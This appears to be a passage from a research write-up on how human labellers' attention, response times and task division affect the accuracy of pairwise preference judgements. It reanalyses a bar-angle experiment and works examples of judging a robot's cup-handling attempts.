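Xing also reanalysed an experiment with known correct answers, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference on choices varied sixfold between participants. For a difference of one level, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Differences in eyesight and effort could account for some of this variation, since $\beta$ doesn't separate them from attention.

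A choice showed which bar was better but almost nothing about how much better. People took 2.2 seconds on average to choose when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Each response time gave about 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits from the choice.

Looking at a bar for an extra second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as large as the increase for one more level of quality. Looking longer may make people more likely to choose a bar, or they may look longer because they are already about to choose it.

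Annotation websites could easily record response times, but the times would be harder to interpret there. A fast answer may mean that the choice was easy or that the person didn't try. Judging angles also takes much less thought than judging a robot's plan or a long piece of writing.

#### Does dividing a task help people notice more?

People might pay more attention to shorter questions. Suppose two attempts of ten options each differ only in how the robot grips a cup during the seventh option, and the gap is 2. If people watch the whole attempts with an attention of 0.2, they choose the better one 60% of the time. If they watch only the seventh option and their attention rises to 1, they choose correctly 88% of the time.

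Dividing the task can make people agree more strongly on the wrong answer when the consequences come later. In the earlier example of the cup left at the edge of a table, people who judge only the first option by its own reward almost always choose the careless way. If they watch both whole attempts instead, they choose the careful way 72% of the time even with an attention of 0.01, because it earns 95 points more in total.

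Someone who judged the first option by regret would avoid this mistake only if they noticed the cup and realised that the robot might knock it off. Dividing the task makes it easier to see the cup but harder to judge how much the cup matters.

The multipliers in these examples are assumptions, because none of the studies measured how dividing a task affects attention. Kompatscher and colleagues' ten experts made slightly fewer errors with groups than with pairs, but they judged sets of clips, not parts of a task. A direct test would use attempts with known final results, including some with early mistakes that cause trouble only later. Some people would compare whole attempts and others would compare single options, with equal time for both. Researchers could then count errors separately for mistakes with immediate and delayed effects. The test would need human labellers, because a simulated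 labeller gives every pair the same attention.
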